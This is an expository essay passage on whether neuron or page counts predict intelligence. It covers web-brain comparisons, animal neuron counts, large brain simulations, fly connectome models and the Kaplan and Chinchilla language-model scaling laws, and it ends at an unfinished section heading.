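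Martin Hilbert and Priscila López measured the world's computing capacity more carefully, and their result was close to Kelly's. According to the University of Southern California, they found that all general-purpose computers together could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second in 2007, in the same general range as the nerve impulses in one human brain. On his website, Hilbert dates the match to 1999. At the 58% annual growth they measured, capacity rose almost fortyfold between 1999 and 2007, so even a careful count leaves the date of brain equivalence uncertain by eight years. Like Kelly's count, theirs adds up unrelated work. This was not a problem for Hilbert and López, because they wanted to measure total capacity and did not claim that it was all one computation.

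### Arthur, Harnad and Sejnowski

Charles Arthur of the *Guardian* answered Kelly's 2008 article within a week, under a headline that called the internet "not as clever as a single (human) brain". Bott (2008), in *Best smackdown of the year (so far)*, quotes some of the mockery. Arthur advised people to run up and down a flight of stairs before reading Kelly, so that they would be breathless enough. The best argument Bott quotes comes from one of Arthur's readers, who compared Kelly's reasoning to calculating that 36,000 Statues of Liberty laid end to end would reach the moon, and concluding that sculptors were working on a space programme. The statues would actually cover about 1% of the distance, but the reader was right that an impressively large number isn't evidence of what anyone is building.

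The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had made a more specific objection two years earlier. In *The Cognitive Killer-App* (2006), he wrote that the web is a huge external memory with usage statistics attached, and that having connections does not make it a thinking brain. He agreed with Kelly that people were coming to rely on Google instead of their own memories, but saw this as part of a shift that began with writing.

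Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute in California, was much more sympathetic. In *When will the Internet become aware of itself?* (Sejnowski, 2006), he compared how much information the brain and the internet could carry and store, rather than matching pages to neurons. He estimated that all the neurons in the human cortex together could in theory send about a terabit (10¹² bits) per second, comparable to the capacity of the internet's main lines. For storage, he assumed about one byte at each of 10¹⁴ synapses, or roughly 10¹⁵ bits in total, comparable to all the data on the internet. He expected the internet to exceed the brain on both measures by 2015.

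This is a better comparison than Kelly's because a bit is the same unit in both systems, although one byte per synapse is still a guess. The figures were rough, and Kelly had put the internet's main lines at ten terabits per second the year before. Sejnowski also noted that capacity differs from use. The brain never reaches its terabit capacity, because only some neurons fire rapidly at any one time and energy is limited.

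Sejnowski was especially interested in how the brain works with so few long connections. Two neurons in the same millimetre-wide column of cortex have about a one in a hundred chance of being directly connected, and for distant neurons the chance is about one in a million. He thought that neurons in different regions might communicate by briefly firing in step, in bursts that resemble the internet's packets. In experiments with monkeys, neurons that responded to the colour or shape an animal was looking for fired more in step, which gave them more influence on other neurons. Internet routers also choose routes, but they do so according to traffic and do not send a packet faster because its contents are relevant to what the rest of the network is processing.

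In a shorter version for *Times Higher Education*, Sejnowski conceded that the internet answers only the questions people think to ask it. He left open whether it was already self-aware, since we cannot be sure which animals are. That may be reasonable for consciousness, but it doesn't support a claim about intelligence, which should show up in what a system can do.

In Slate's *Could the Internet Ever "Wake Up"?* (2012), the neuroscientist Christof Koch made the comparison again, this time between the internet's 10¹⁸ transistors and the brain's 10¹⁵ synapses, and thought that it might already "feel like something" to be the internet. Kelly had compared transistors with neurons. Counting synapses instead reduced the internet's advantage from a millionfold or more to a thousandfold. The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that the brain's connections are organised to serve specific purposes,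 and that a network built for entirely different purposes was very unlikely to share the organisation that consciousness needs.

### What clicks taught the search engines

The best defence of Kelly is that he described a way for the web to learn from its users, through their clicks and the captions they put on photographs. Search engines did learn from such traces. In an October 2008 essay, *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, Kelly pointed out that Google had learned to correct misspellings from people who spelled correctly.

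Google also gave links something like a strength, which they don't have on the page itself. Its PageRank method scores a page by the scores of the pages that link to it. In the simplest version, a program repeatedly divides each page's score equally among the pages it links to, until the scores stop changing. If page A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A, then A and C end up with 0.4 each and B with 0.2. If C's author then adds a link to B, B's score rises to 0.33 and A's falls to 0.22, so B moves above A in the results other people see.

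So links and clicks contained information from which a program could gain an ability, but the program did the learning. Google's engineers wrote it, chose what counted as a good result and ran it on machines that worked together on the same task. The pages and links were its data. Later developers also used links to choose text for training language models. Kelly called services like Google's the "learning center" of a larger organism, but a search engine can learn from the web whether or not the rest of the web is part of a mind.

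The method also worked long before the web approached the size of a brain. Alpert and Hajaj, quoted in Slashdot's *Google URL Index Hits 1 Trillion*, recall that a single workstation could once compute PageRank for 26 million pages in a couple of hours. By 2008, Google had found more than 30,000 times as many addresses.

Kelly at least tried to make his idea testable in his 2008 essay. He described four stages, in which a manufactured superorganism becomes autonomous, then smart, then conscious, and he thought the Machine was entering the third. For that stage he predicted the network would learn more languages, answer more questions and handle more money. All of this happened, but it would also have happened if companies had simply kept improving their software. For the fourth stage he predicted the Machine would form a map of itself and use it to control its own behaviour. That would have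 been much stronger evidence, but neither the number of pages nor of links gave any reason to expect it.

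## Neuron counts in animals and in brain simulations

Kelly and the others who compared the web with a brain assumed that the number of neurons or synapses is a good guide to what a brain can do. Animals are a fair test of this assumption because their brains all consist of neurons. We can compare an elephant with a person without deciding how many hyperlinks equal a synapse.

### Elephants, whales and dissolved brains

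In stereology, the older way to estimate the number of cells in a brain, researchers count the cells in small samples of brain slices and scale up, which takes a long time for a large brain. In 2005 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced a quicker method, the isotropic fractionator. As *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* describes it, researchers dissolve brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain, then shake the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly. They dye the nuclei, count those in small samples under a microscope, and use a second marker to find out what share came from neurons. If a hundredth of a millilitre contains 1,000 nuclei, half of them from neurons, a litre contains nuclei from 50 million neurons.

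The usual figure for the human brain, 86 billion neurons, is an average from four men who died between the ages of 50 and 71, according to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, compared the available studies and found that they support only a range of 61 to 99 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that about 16 billion of the neurons are in the cortex. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement.

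An African elephant's brain is about three times as large as a human's and has three times as many neurons. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons, 251 billion of them in the cerebellum. The elephant's cortex has twice the volume of a human cortex but only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third as many.

The cortical neuron count fits elephants' abilities better than the total count, which would make them far more intelligent than people. Elephants have good long-term memories, but *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* ranks them below chimpanzees at using tools and at recognising themselves in a mirror. Their huge cerebellum may serve the trunk, which has about 90,000 bundles of muscle fibres. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* reports that the cerebellum is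 relatively about 15% larger in African elephants, which pinch objects with the tip of the trunk, than in Asian elephants, which wrap the trunk around them. This link to the trunk is only a suggestion, but it would mean that the extra neurons support a skill that tests of reasoning don't measure.

Damage to the cortex impairs reasoning and language far more than damage to the cerebellum does, which is a reason to compare cortical neurons that doesn't depend on where humans rank. But someone who wants humans to come first could always pick a part of the brain in which they do, so the choice still needs to be tested on animals that nobody had in mind when making it. Whales are a hard test. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, a stereological study of ten long-finned pilot whales, found an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of a mammal's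 cortex. Even the lowest count, 29.1 billion, is well above the human average. Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019), in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, credited the killer whale with more cortical neurons than any other mammal.

Herculano-Houzel's side disputes such figures. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* cites an earlier prediction by the same team, based on dissolved brains of the whales' hoofed relatives, that a pilot whale would have only about 3 billion cortical neurons. The methods can't easily explain this twelvefold difference, because they give similar results for human brains. But the 3 billion is an extrapolation from other species, whereas the researchers who reported 37.2 billion had examined pilot whales. The minke whale study acknowledges that the high counts, if they are right, refute the hypothesis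 that the number of cortical neurons is the most direct predictor of cognitive ability. Defenders of the hypothesis could correctly reply that nobody knows how clever a pilot whale is, but in that case the pilot whale can't be evidence for the hypothesis either.

### Neuron counts and test scores

The evidence that neuron counts predict intelligence is stronger within a group of related animals. The minke whale study cites research in which cognitive ability rises with the number of cortical neurons among primates, and with the number of neurons in the corresponding part of the brain among birds. Gorillas and orangutans have the most cortical neurons of any primates after humans, about half as many as people have.

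Many of the larger comparisons measure brain size rather than count neurons. This is a reasonable substitute in primates, whose neuron numbers rise roughly in proportion to brain size, but it can mislead in other animals. Among eight carnivore species, dogs had the most cortical neurons but not the largest brains. An effect of brain size in carnivores may therefore not be evidence of an effect of neuron number.

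*The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* reviews research in which larger-brained species showed more self-control and had higher combined scores on several tests, such as working out where a hidden object had gone. An older measure compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* finds that absolute brain size predicts the abilities of primates better than this ratio does. But body size alone seemed to predict them better still, and the paper calls the underlying data on ability neither accurate nor comprehensive. Being heavier probably does not itself make a primate more intelligent. Large primates differ from small ones in many ways, and a correlation across species cannot show which of these differences affect ability.

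Some tests show no effect of brain size. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, species that live in larger groups were better at judging whether a competitor could see a piece of food, but species with larger brains were not. The study compared so few species that it could have missed a modest effect of brain size, though the trend was slightly negative.

A rule about brain size that holds in one group of animals can fail badly in another, as birds show. According to *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016), larger-brained birds did better on a test of motor self-control, in which an animal must resist reaching straight for food it can see. But the birds as a group matched primates with much larger brains, and *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that three members of the crow family did as well as great apes.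 Birds pack their neurons more densely than primates do, so the gap in neuron numbers is smaller than the gap in brain size, though it remains.

If neuron count directly determined intelligence, it should also predict differences between individuals of the same species. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* summarises the mixed results. Guppies bred for larger brains did better, laboratory mice with more neurons did not, and in people there is a moderate effect that differs between the sexes. Human cortical neuron counts vary by a factor of two or more within a single study, although some of that is probably measurement error. The average human also has twice as many cortical neurons as the average gorilla, yet nobody at the low end of the human range is limited to a gorilla's abilities.

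Among primates, the number of cortical neurons is a fair guide to general problem-solving ability, although the evidence is disputed. Among birds, brain size correlates with motor self-control. Neither relation holds reliably in other groups. The whole-brain neuron count is the least useful because the cerebellum can contain most of the neurons.

### A billion neurons by 2001

Simulating a brain with as many neurons as a real one also requires deciding how to connect them. In the 1990s Hugo de Garis, head of the Brain Builder Group at the ATR laboratories near Kyoto, planned to use simulated evolution to determine the connections. The aims of his CAM-Brain project included building an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001 and controlling a robot kitten with a thousand behaviours.

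*CAM-Brain: ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (de Garis, 1996) describes how a network would grow in a grid of cells in a computer's memory. At each tick, every cell changes according to its own state and its neighbours'. Instructions such as "extend", "turn left" and "split" travel along a trail of cells and make it branch. Where two trails collide, they may form a synapse. The program then sends signals through the finished network, scores the output, and combines and mutates the instructions of the most successful networks to make the next generation. The two-dimensional version needed 11,000 handwritten rules for the cells, and de Garis expected the three-dimensional one to need about 150,000.

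The results by the end of 1995 were small. Networks evolved to grow many synapses, to hold a constant output and to produce a regular wave, which took a full day on a workstation. The most brain-like network output the direction and speed of a line moving across 16 artificial retinal neurons. In earlier work, de Garis had evolved more conventional networks that made a simulated four-legged creature walk, turn, mate and peck at food.

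He expected faster hardware to make much larger networks possible. A workstation took 6.6 minutes to grow and test one network of four neurons, or 4.6 days for a hundred generations of ten networks. MIT's CAM-8, a $40,000 machine that updated 200 million cells a second, would cut this to 50 seconds. He calculated that a hundred such machines, built with the electronics he expected in 2001, could evolve a billion neurons in about two months.

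The calculation uses a hundred generations for a network of a billion neurons, the same number as for a network of four. De Garis called his time estimates lower bounds. A deeper difficulty was that networks can't be evolved without a way to score them, which requires somebody to decide what the network is for. De Garis asked what anyone would want to do with an artificial brain of a billion neurons, and wrote that even a thousand neurons raised the same question.

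The hardware did improve. *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, by de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, describes a machine that evolved a module of about 1,000 neurons in about a second and could combine up to 32,000 modules, or 40 million neurons. But people still had to specify what each module should do and how to connect it to the others. Even at ten minutes per module, one person working eight-hour days would need almost two years for 32,000 modules, and more than fifty years for enough modules to reach a billion neurons. In December 1997 de Garis wrote on his website, quoted in the forum post *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*, that the project was on schedule, and he gave his progress as 10 million neurons rather than in terms of behaviours. The project ended in 2000, according to Transhumanism Wiki's *Hugo de Garis*, and the machine's full capacity was 4% of the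 original goal.

### One second in fifty days

On 27 October 2005, two months after Kelly's article on the web appeared, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich finished running a simulation the size of a human brain, with 100 billion neurons and almost a quadrillion (10¹⁵) synapses. Izhikevich recounts in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* that simulating one second of brain activity took 50 days on 27 ordinary processors, which is more than four million times slower than real time.

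The wiring followed anatomical data from the visual cortex of cats, which Izhikevich's institute had used for a smaller and more detailed model. According to the institute's account in *large brain simulations*, the human-sized version had "the same anatomy but no plasticity", so its synapses could not change with use and it could not learn. One second would have been too short to learn much anyway. The model did produce alpha and gamma rhythms, which also occur in real brains, and groups of neurons switched between active and quiet states. These are signs that the simulated tissue behaved somewhat like brain tissue, but not that it was intelligent, since a sleeping brain also has rhythms.

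Izhikevich wrote that he had always been more interested in the smallest, simplest and slowest brain that would still show intelligence, and in which of its parts were essential.

### The cat that did not chase the rat

In November 2009 a team led by Dharmendra Modha at IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, with more than a billion neurons and nearly 10 trillion synapses. It used all 147,456 processors of Dawn, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, and ran about a hundred to a thousand times slower than real time. Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, describes it as the latest in a series:

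| Scale and date | Neurons | Synapses | Computer memory | Memory per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of a mouse, December 2006 | 8 million | 52 billion | 1 terabyte | 19 bytes |
| Rat, April 2007 | 58 million | 461 billion | 8 terabytes | 17 bytes |
| 1% of a human, March 2009 | 200 million | 1.97 trillion | 32 terabytes | 16 bytes |
| Cat, November 2009 | 1.62 billion | 8.61 trillion | 144 terabytes | 17 bytes |

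Each computer had nearly the same amount of memory per simulated synapse. The team simulated as many synapses as would fit, so moving from rat to cat mainly meant using a computer with 18 times the memory. Berkeley Lab's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* reports that the national laboratory also benefited, because a run that filled the whole machine helped to find faults in it.

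Much of the wiring came from a statistical map of the cat's cortex, which gives the likelihood that one type of cell connects to another but not which individual cells do. The synapses could change, unlike those in Izhikevich's large model. In a demonstration, the team showed the model an image of the IBM logo and watched activity spread from one layer and region to the next, in a pattern that resembled recordings from real brains. Modha pointed out that the model was not learning the logo. He also wrote that the rat-scale simulation "does not sniff cheese" and the cat-scale one "does not chase the rat", because neuroscientists did not yet know how to wire up a thinking system.

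Five days after the announcement, Henry Markram, who led the rival Blue Brain project in Lausanne, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and copied reporters. He called the claim a scam and a hoax, and eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* quotes him describing it as a mass deception of the public. His scientific objection was to Modha's simulated neurons. Scientific American explained the following year that they had only a cell body, whereas Blue Brain divided each neuron into hundreds of electrical compartments with different properties.

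IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) took a more favourable view of the work. Modha had corrected every journalist who wrote of a cat brain, insisting on "cat-scale", and the simulation won him a prize for high-performance computing. Spreading it so evenly that the workload varied by only 0.3% across the processors was an achievement. The project aimed to help design computer chips modelled on the brain, and size was relevant to that purpose because the cat-scale run corresponded to a thousand planned chips of a million neurons each. But "cat-scale" still suggests a cat, and the model was no more like one than a mouse-sized model would have been.

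The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung thought that Markram's criticism also applied to Markram's own project, Blue Brain. In a book extract published in Scientific American as *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, he writes that anyone can solve a huge number of equations and call the result a brain. Blue Brain had more realistic neurons, but it connected them largely by chance, wherever their simulated branches touched, because nobody had a wiring diagram of the cortex. Neither project had a clear test of whether it was getting closer to a working brain.

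Larger simulations followed, with the same limits. In 2012 IBM simulated 530 billion neurons, six times the number in a human brain, at 1,542 times slower than real time. Its researchers said they had "not built a biologically realistic simulation of the complete human brain" (quoted in *human-scale neural network simulation*). A simulation of 1.73 billion neurons on Japan's K computer took 40 minutes to simulate each second of activity. Its purpose was to test the software and the machine, according to *Supercomputer used to create giant neuronal network simulation* (Medical Design Briefs). More recent work has modelled one whole hemisphere of the human cortex in reduced form. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes such models as now feasible, but harder to fit to a particular person, or to understand, than much simpler ones, because of their size and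 many assumptions.

### A fly's wiring, neuron by neuron

IEEE Spectrum remarked in 2009 that nobody had simulated even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated much of that reaction with 127,400 neurons, less than one ten-thousandth as many as the cat-scale model.

This was possible because researchers had used electron microscope images of a fly's brain to trace its *connectome*, a wiring diagram that records which neurons connect and by how many synapses. Shiu and colleagues gave every simulated neuron the same simple behaviour. Incoming signals raise or lower its voltage in proportion to the number of synapses, the voltage drifts back to its resting level, and the neuron fires if the voltage passes a threshold. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar,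 activity spread to the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube.

That result alone proves little, because the researchers chose the model's one adjustable value, the strength of a single synapse, to produce it. A screen of 106 cell types provides better evidence. The model predicted that 11 of them would trigger the motor neuron. When the researchers used light to switch on each type in living flies, 10 of those 11 made the flies extend the proboscis, as did only 4 of the other 95. The researchers also shuffled the connection strengths in the model while keeping the same overall set. The sugar signal then reached the motor neuron in 1 run out of 100, compared with every run on the real wiring.

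Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with a whole simulated animal in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They ran a connectome of 172,433 neurons, covering the brain and nerve cord, inside a model of a fly's body and let it search for odour sources behind walls. As a control, they rewired the network at random but preserved each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections and whether each connection excites or inhibits. The two networks therefore had the same numbers of neurons and connections. The original reached 95% of the sources and the rewired one 18%, while a fly wandering at random would have reached about 7%.

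This is strong evidence that the arrangement matters, but the network did less of the navigating than these figures suggest. The network determined how attractive the odour was, and a handwritten rule chose the turning direction from the difference in odour between left and right. When the researchers fixed the attraction at its normal value by hand, 17 of 20 rewired flies found all three sources in a smaller test, so scrambling the wiring had mostly destroyed one useful signal.

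The model also made errors that point to what a connectome leaves out. The researchers tested 15 pathways whose role in the fly was already known, and only seven met every criterion. The neuron that triggers the escape jump failed to drive its motor neuron, because in real flies the two share an electrical connection that the wiring diagram does not record. About 68% of the cells that encode smells responded to any odour, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly. The network stayed active even without an odour until the researchers cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15%.

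Training can supply some of the missing values. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) modelled 45,669 neurons of the fly's visual system. The connectome fixed which neurons were connected and how many synapses they shared, which left 734 unknown values, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds. The researchers adjusted these by training the network to detect motion in video, much as developers train an artificial neural network, without recordings of neural activity. They then compared the model with 26 earlier studies. Taken together, the trained networks correctly predicted whether cells respond more to light getting brighter or darker for all 32 cell types with a known preference. With the real wiring but random values, the model still predicted most of these preferences correctly, but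 it was poor at predicting which cells respond to motion in a particular direction. Training with a coarse wiring diagram that showed only the connections between cell types also gave poor predictions.

*FPGAFly* (2026) describes a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons running on a single chip. Knowing how the neurons behave is a harder problem than building the hardware. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had their wiring diagram since the 1980s. Yet Seung explained that nobody had come close to simulating the whole system, because most of the neurons do not fire in spikes and the diagram did not show which synapses excite and which inhibit. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, even a recent detailed model of the worm, its body and its surroundings covers one kind of behaviour rather than the entire nervous system.

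Other researchers build a controller around a connectome and train it to move a body, as *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) does for walking. The resulting movement can be more accurate, but it is weaker evidence about the wiring. Minnick and colleagues cite an experiment that connected the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly through a decoder trained to imitate real flies. The simulated fly walked like a real one.

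## Parameters, data and loss: the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

People who simulated large brains could match the number of neurons but had no good way to find the right connections. Developers of artificial neural networks find the connections by training, so they could train a small network and a large one on the same task and measure how much the extra size helped.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, did this for four tasks at Baidu, a Chinese search company. Their networks translated German into English, predicted the next word or character in a text, classified photographs and transcribed speech. For each task, the researchers trained networks on larger and larger portions of a dataset, roughly doubling the amount each time, and looked for the network size that did best on each portion. In every task the error fell along a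 *power law*, which means that multiplying the data by ten always multiplied the error by the same factor:

error ≈ *a* / *D*^β

Here *D* is the amount of data, *a* is a constant, and the exponent β determines how steeply the error falls. For speech, β was about 0.30, so ten times the data halved the error. For predicting words it was only 0.066, so ten times the text lowered the loss by 14%, and halving the loss would take nearly 40,000 times as much text. Most earlier theory had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, and nobody could explain the smaller values. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), a follow-up, used the curves to estimate how much data each task would need to reach a target accuracy, and found that language needed the most.

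The power law had limits for both small and large datasets. With fewer than about 25 photographs of each kind of object, the networks did no better than guessing. The researchers expected every curve to flatten eventually as the data grew, if only because people had mislabelled some of the examples. Small networks also ran out of capacity early. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million after about 860 hours.

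For word prediction, a network trained on ten times the text needed about five times the parameters. Data therefore had to grow faster than network size, the opposite of the advice that developers of language models followed a few years later.

### Three laws for language models

Kaplan and colleagues concentrated on language and varied parameters, data and compute separately. They used the Transformer, the design behind most large language models since, and trained it on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. For each quantity, they fitted a power law that applies when the other two are not holding the model back:

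| Quantity | Fitted law for the loss | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, *N* | (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076 | 16% lower loss |
| Data, *D* tokens | (5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*)^0.095 | 20% lower loss |
| Training compute, *C* FLOP, divided in the best way | (2.7 × 10²⁸ / *C*)^0.050 | 11% lower loss |

The 16% depends only on the exponent, because 10^−0.076 is 0.84. The law gives a loss of 2.83 for a model with 100 million parameters and 2.38 for one with a billion. In terms of perplexity, the larger model's uncertainty is like a choice among 11 equally likely tokens instead of 17. Another tenfold increase, to 10 billion parameters, lowers the loss by 16% again, to 1.99. Each tenfold increase therefore lowers the loss by a little less than the one before, 0.38 after 0.45.

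These gains require enough text. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts loss from parameters and data together. With 22 billion tokens, going from 100 million to a billion parameters lowers the predicted loss by 15%. With only a billion tokens, it lowers the loss by less than 6%, and going on to 10 billion parameters lowers it by a further 1.5%. The larger model starts to learn peculiarities of its training text that don't help it predict other text.

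A model's proportions had little effect on its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. Only models with a single layer or extreme proportions fell clearly off the trend. Kaplan and colleagues trained every model after choosing its shape, so training could find values that suited that shape. In the fly simulations, by contrast, rewiring the network at random ruined its behaviour even though the counts stayed the same, but nobody retrained the network after rewiring it.

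"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found a clean relationship between loss and parameter count only when it left out the *embedding tables*, which hold the parameters that turn tokens into numbers. When these were counted, the loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well.

### GPT-3 and the advice to build bigger

The laws also suggested how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Larger models learned more from each token, so it seemed best to train a very large model and stop well before it had learned all it could. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." They calculated that the best parameter count grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27, so with ten times the compute, the model should have 5.4 times the parameters and train on 1.9 times the text.

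OpenAI tested the trend with GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the largest more than a hundred times the size of any in the earlier study. The loss kept falling with compute along the same power law for another two orders of magnitude, with at most a slight departure. This is good evidence for the trend, because the researchers had published the curve before anyone trained the larger models. GPT-3 also improved on specific tasks, such as supplying the missing last word of a passage. Given a few examples, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 68% for the previous best system.

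However, the GPT-3 experiments did not test the advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. OpenAI trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, which gave the smallest 2,400 tokens per parameter and the largest fewer than two. A test would have required using the largest model's compute to train a smaller model on more text.

Kaplan and colleagues had found a contradiction in their own formulas. They recommended increasing the training text so slowly as compute grew that the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. They estimated that this would happen at just under 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the laws to fail by then.

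In December 2021 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind described Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that had used about two-thirds of that much compute. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reported that smaller models in the same family, with 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, closely followed a power law. Gopher did noticeably worse than that power law predicted on many collections of text. The paper suggested that Gopher had trained for too short a time or that the trend itself bends at this scale. Three months later another DeepMind paper gave strong evidence that Gopher had seen too little text.

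### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways:

1. They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time. For any amount of compute, they could then look up which model had the lowest loss at that point.
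2. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. A small model could read a lot of text on a given budget but had little capacity, while a large one had the capacity but read very little. The loss was lowest in between, and a parabola through the results located the minimum.
3. They fitted one formula to all the final losses.

The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for how fast the parameter count should grow with compute, far below the 0.73 of 2020. Parameters and training text should therefore grow at about the same rate, each roughly tripling when compute grows tenfold. The first two methods also implied about 20 tokens for every parameter. At roughly that ratio, GPT-3 should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times as many as it was.

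The formula from the third method is

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

with *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The constant *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The other two terms are the additional losses from having too few parameters and too little data.

DeepMind then trained a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as Gopher, a quarter of its parameters and more than four times its text. Putting both models into the formula gives the following losses, with each entry rounded separately:

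| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited parameters | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss by 0.03 relative to Gopher's, and its additional text lowers it by 0.09. The net difference is only 0.06, but the two models differed considerably on tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, worse in four and equally well in two. Professional forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, so Chinchilla passed their forecast more than a year early. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of reasoning and language tasks, it scored 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. It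 also matched or beat GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG on most of the tests they had in common, and it needed much less computation to run.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled. Hoffmann and colleagues also used a better method for updating Chinchilla's parameters and stored them more precisely. These changes clearly lowered the loss in a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, so they probably explain some of Chinchilla's advantage. Chinchilla was also trained on more web text, which might have included more of the test material, so they gave less weight to its scores for predicting text. But they also trained two smaller models with 10²¹ FLOP each, and the one with 2.8 billion parameters, close to their own recommendation, ended with a lower loss than the one with 4.7 billion, about the size recommended in 2020.

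### Why the 2020 advice favoured parameters

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the *learning rate*, which determines how far training moves each parameter at a step (0.05 in the taxi example). Developers usually raise it gradually during a warm-up period and then lower it over the rest of training, and lowering it noticeably reduces the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had scheduled the decrease for runs of about 130 billion tokens. They took the loss of a shorter run from partway through a long one, when the learning rate was still high, so short runs looked worse than they could have been.

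This is plausible, but it turned out to explain little. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 set-up with models of up to 901 million parameters and then corrected one feature after another. They measured how the best parameter count grew with compute:

| Set-up | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.84 |
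| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also fit the decline of the learning rate to each run | 0.57 |
| Instead of the decline, tune the learning rate and related settings for each model size | 0.50 |

The starting value is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had already corrected that published figure for one of these problems, the use of a fixed number of tokens per training step. Their uncorrected figure was 0.88.

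The last layer of a language model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this step out of their compute estimates. This excluded about 10% of the computation for the larger models in the reproduction but about 90% for the smallest, so small models seemed to use far less compute than they did. The warm-up also affected small models most. It lasted 1.6 billion tokens for every model, longer than a small model's entire training should have been. Small models therefore needed extra text just to get past the warm-up, and larger models seemed to need little more text than small ones.

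In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) traced most of the disagreement to how the two teams counted parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues included the embedding tables, whereas Kaplan and colleagues did not. These tables are a tiny part of a large model but about half of a model with 10 million other parameters. When Pearce and Song left the tables out of the 2022 formula and simulated models of the sizes used in 2020, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the 0.73 reported in 2020.

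They also trained five very small models and analysed the results both ways. The exponent was 0.49 with every parameter included and 0.74 without the embedding tables, so the same five models could support either piece of advice. Leaving out the tables had given Kaplan and colleagues their clean relation between parameters and loss, but it distorted their estimate of how to allocate compute.

The two explanations differ in emphasis, since Porian and colleagues attribute a larger share to the training settings. But both teams found that learning rate decay made little difference and that the errors were largest for small models. Such errors change the slope of a scaling law, so extrapolating from small models gives wrong predictions for large ones, even though each measurement may look reasonable.

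### An error in the 2022 formula

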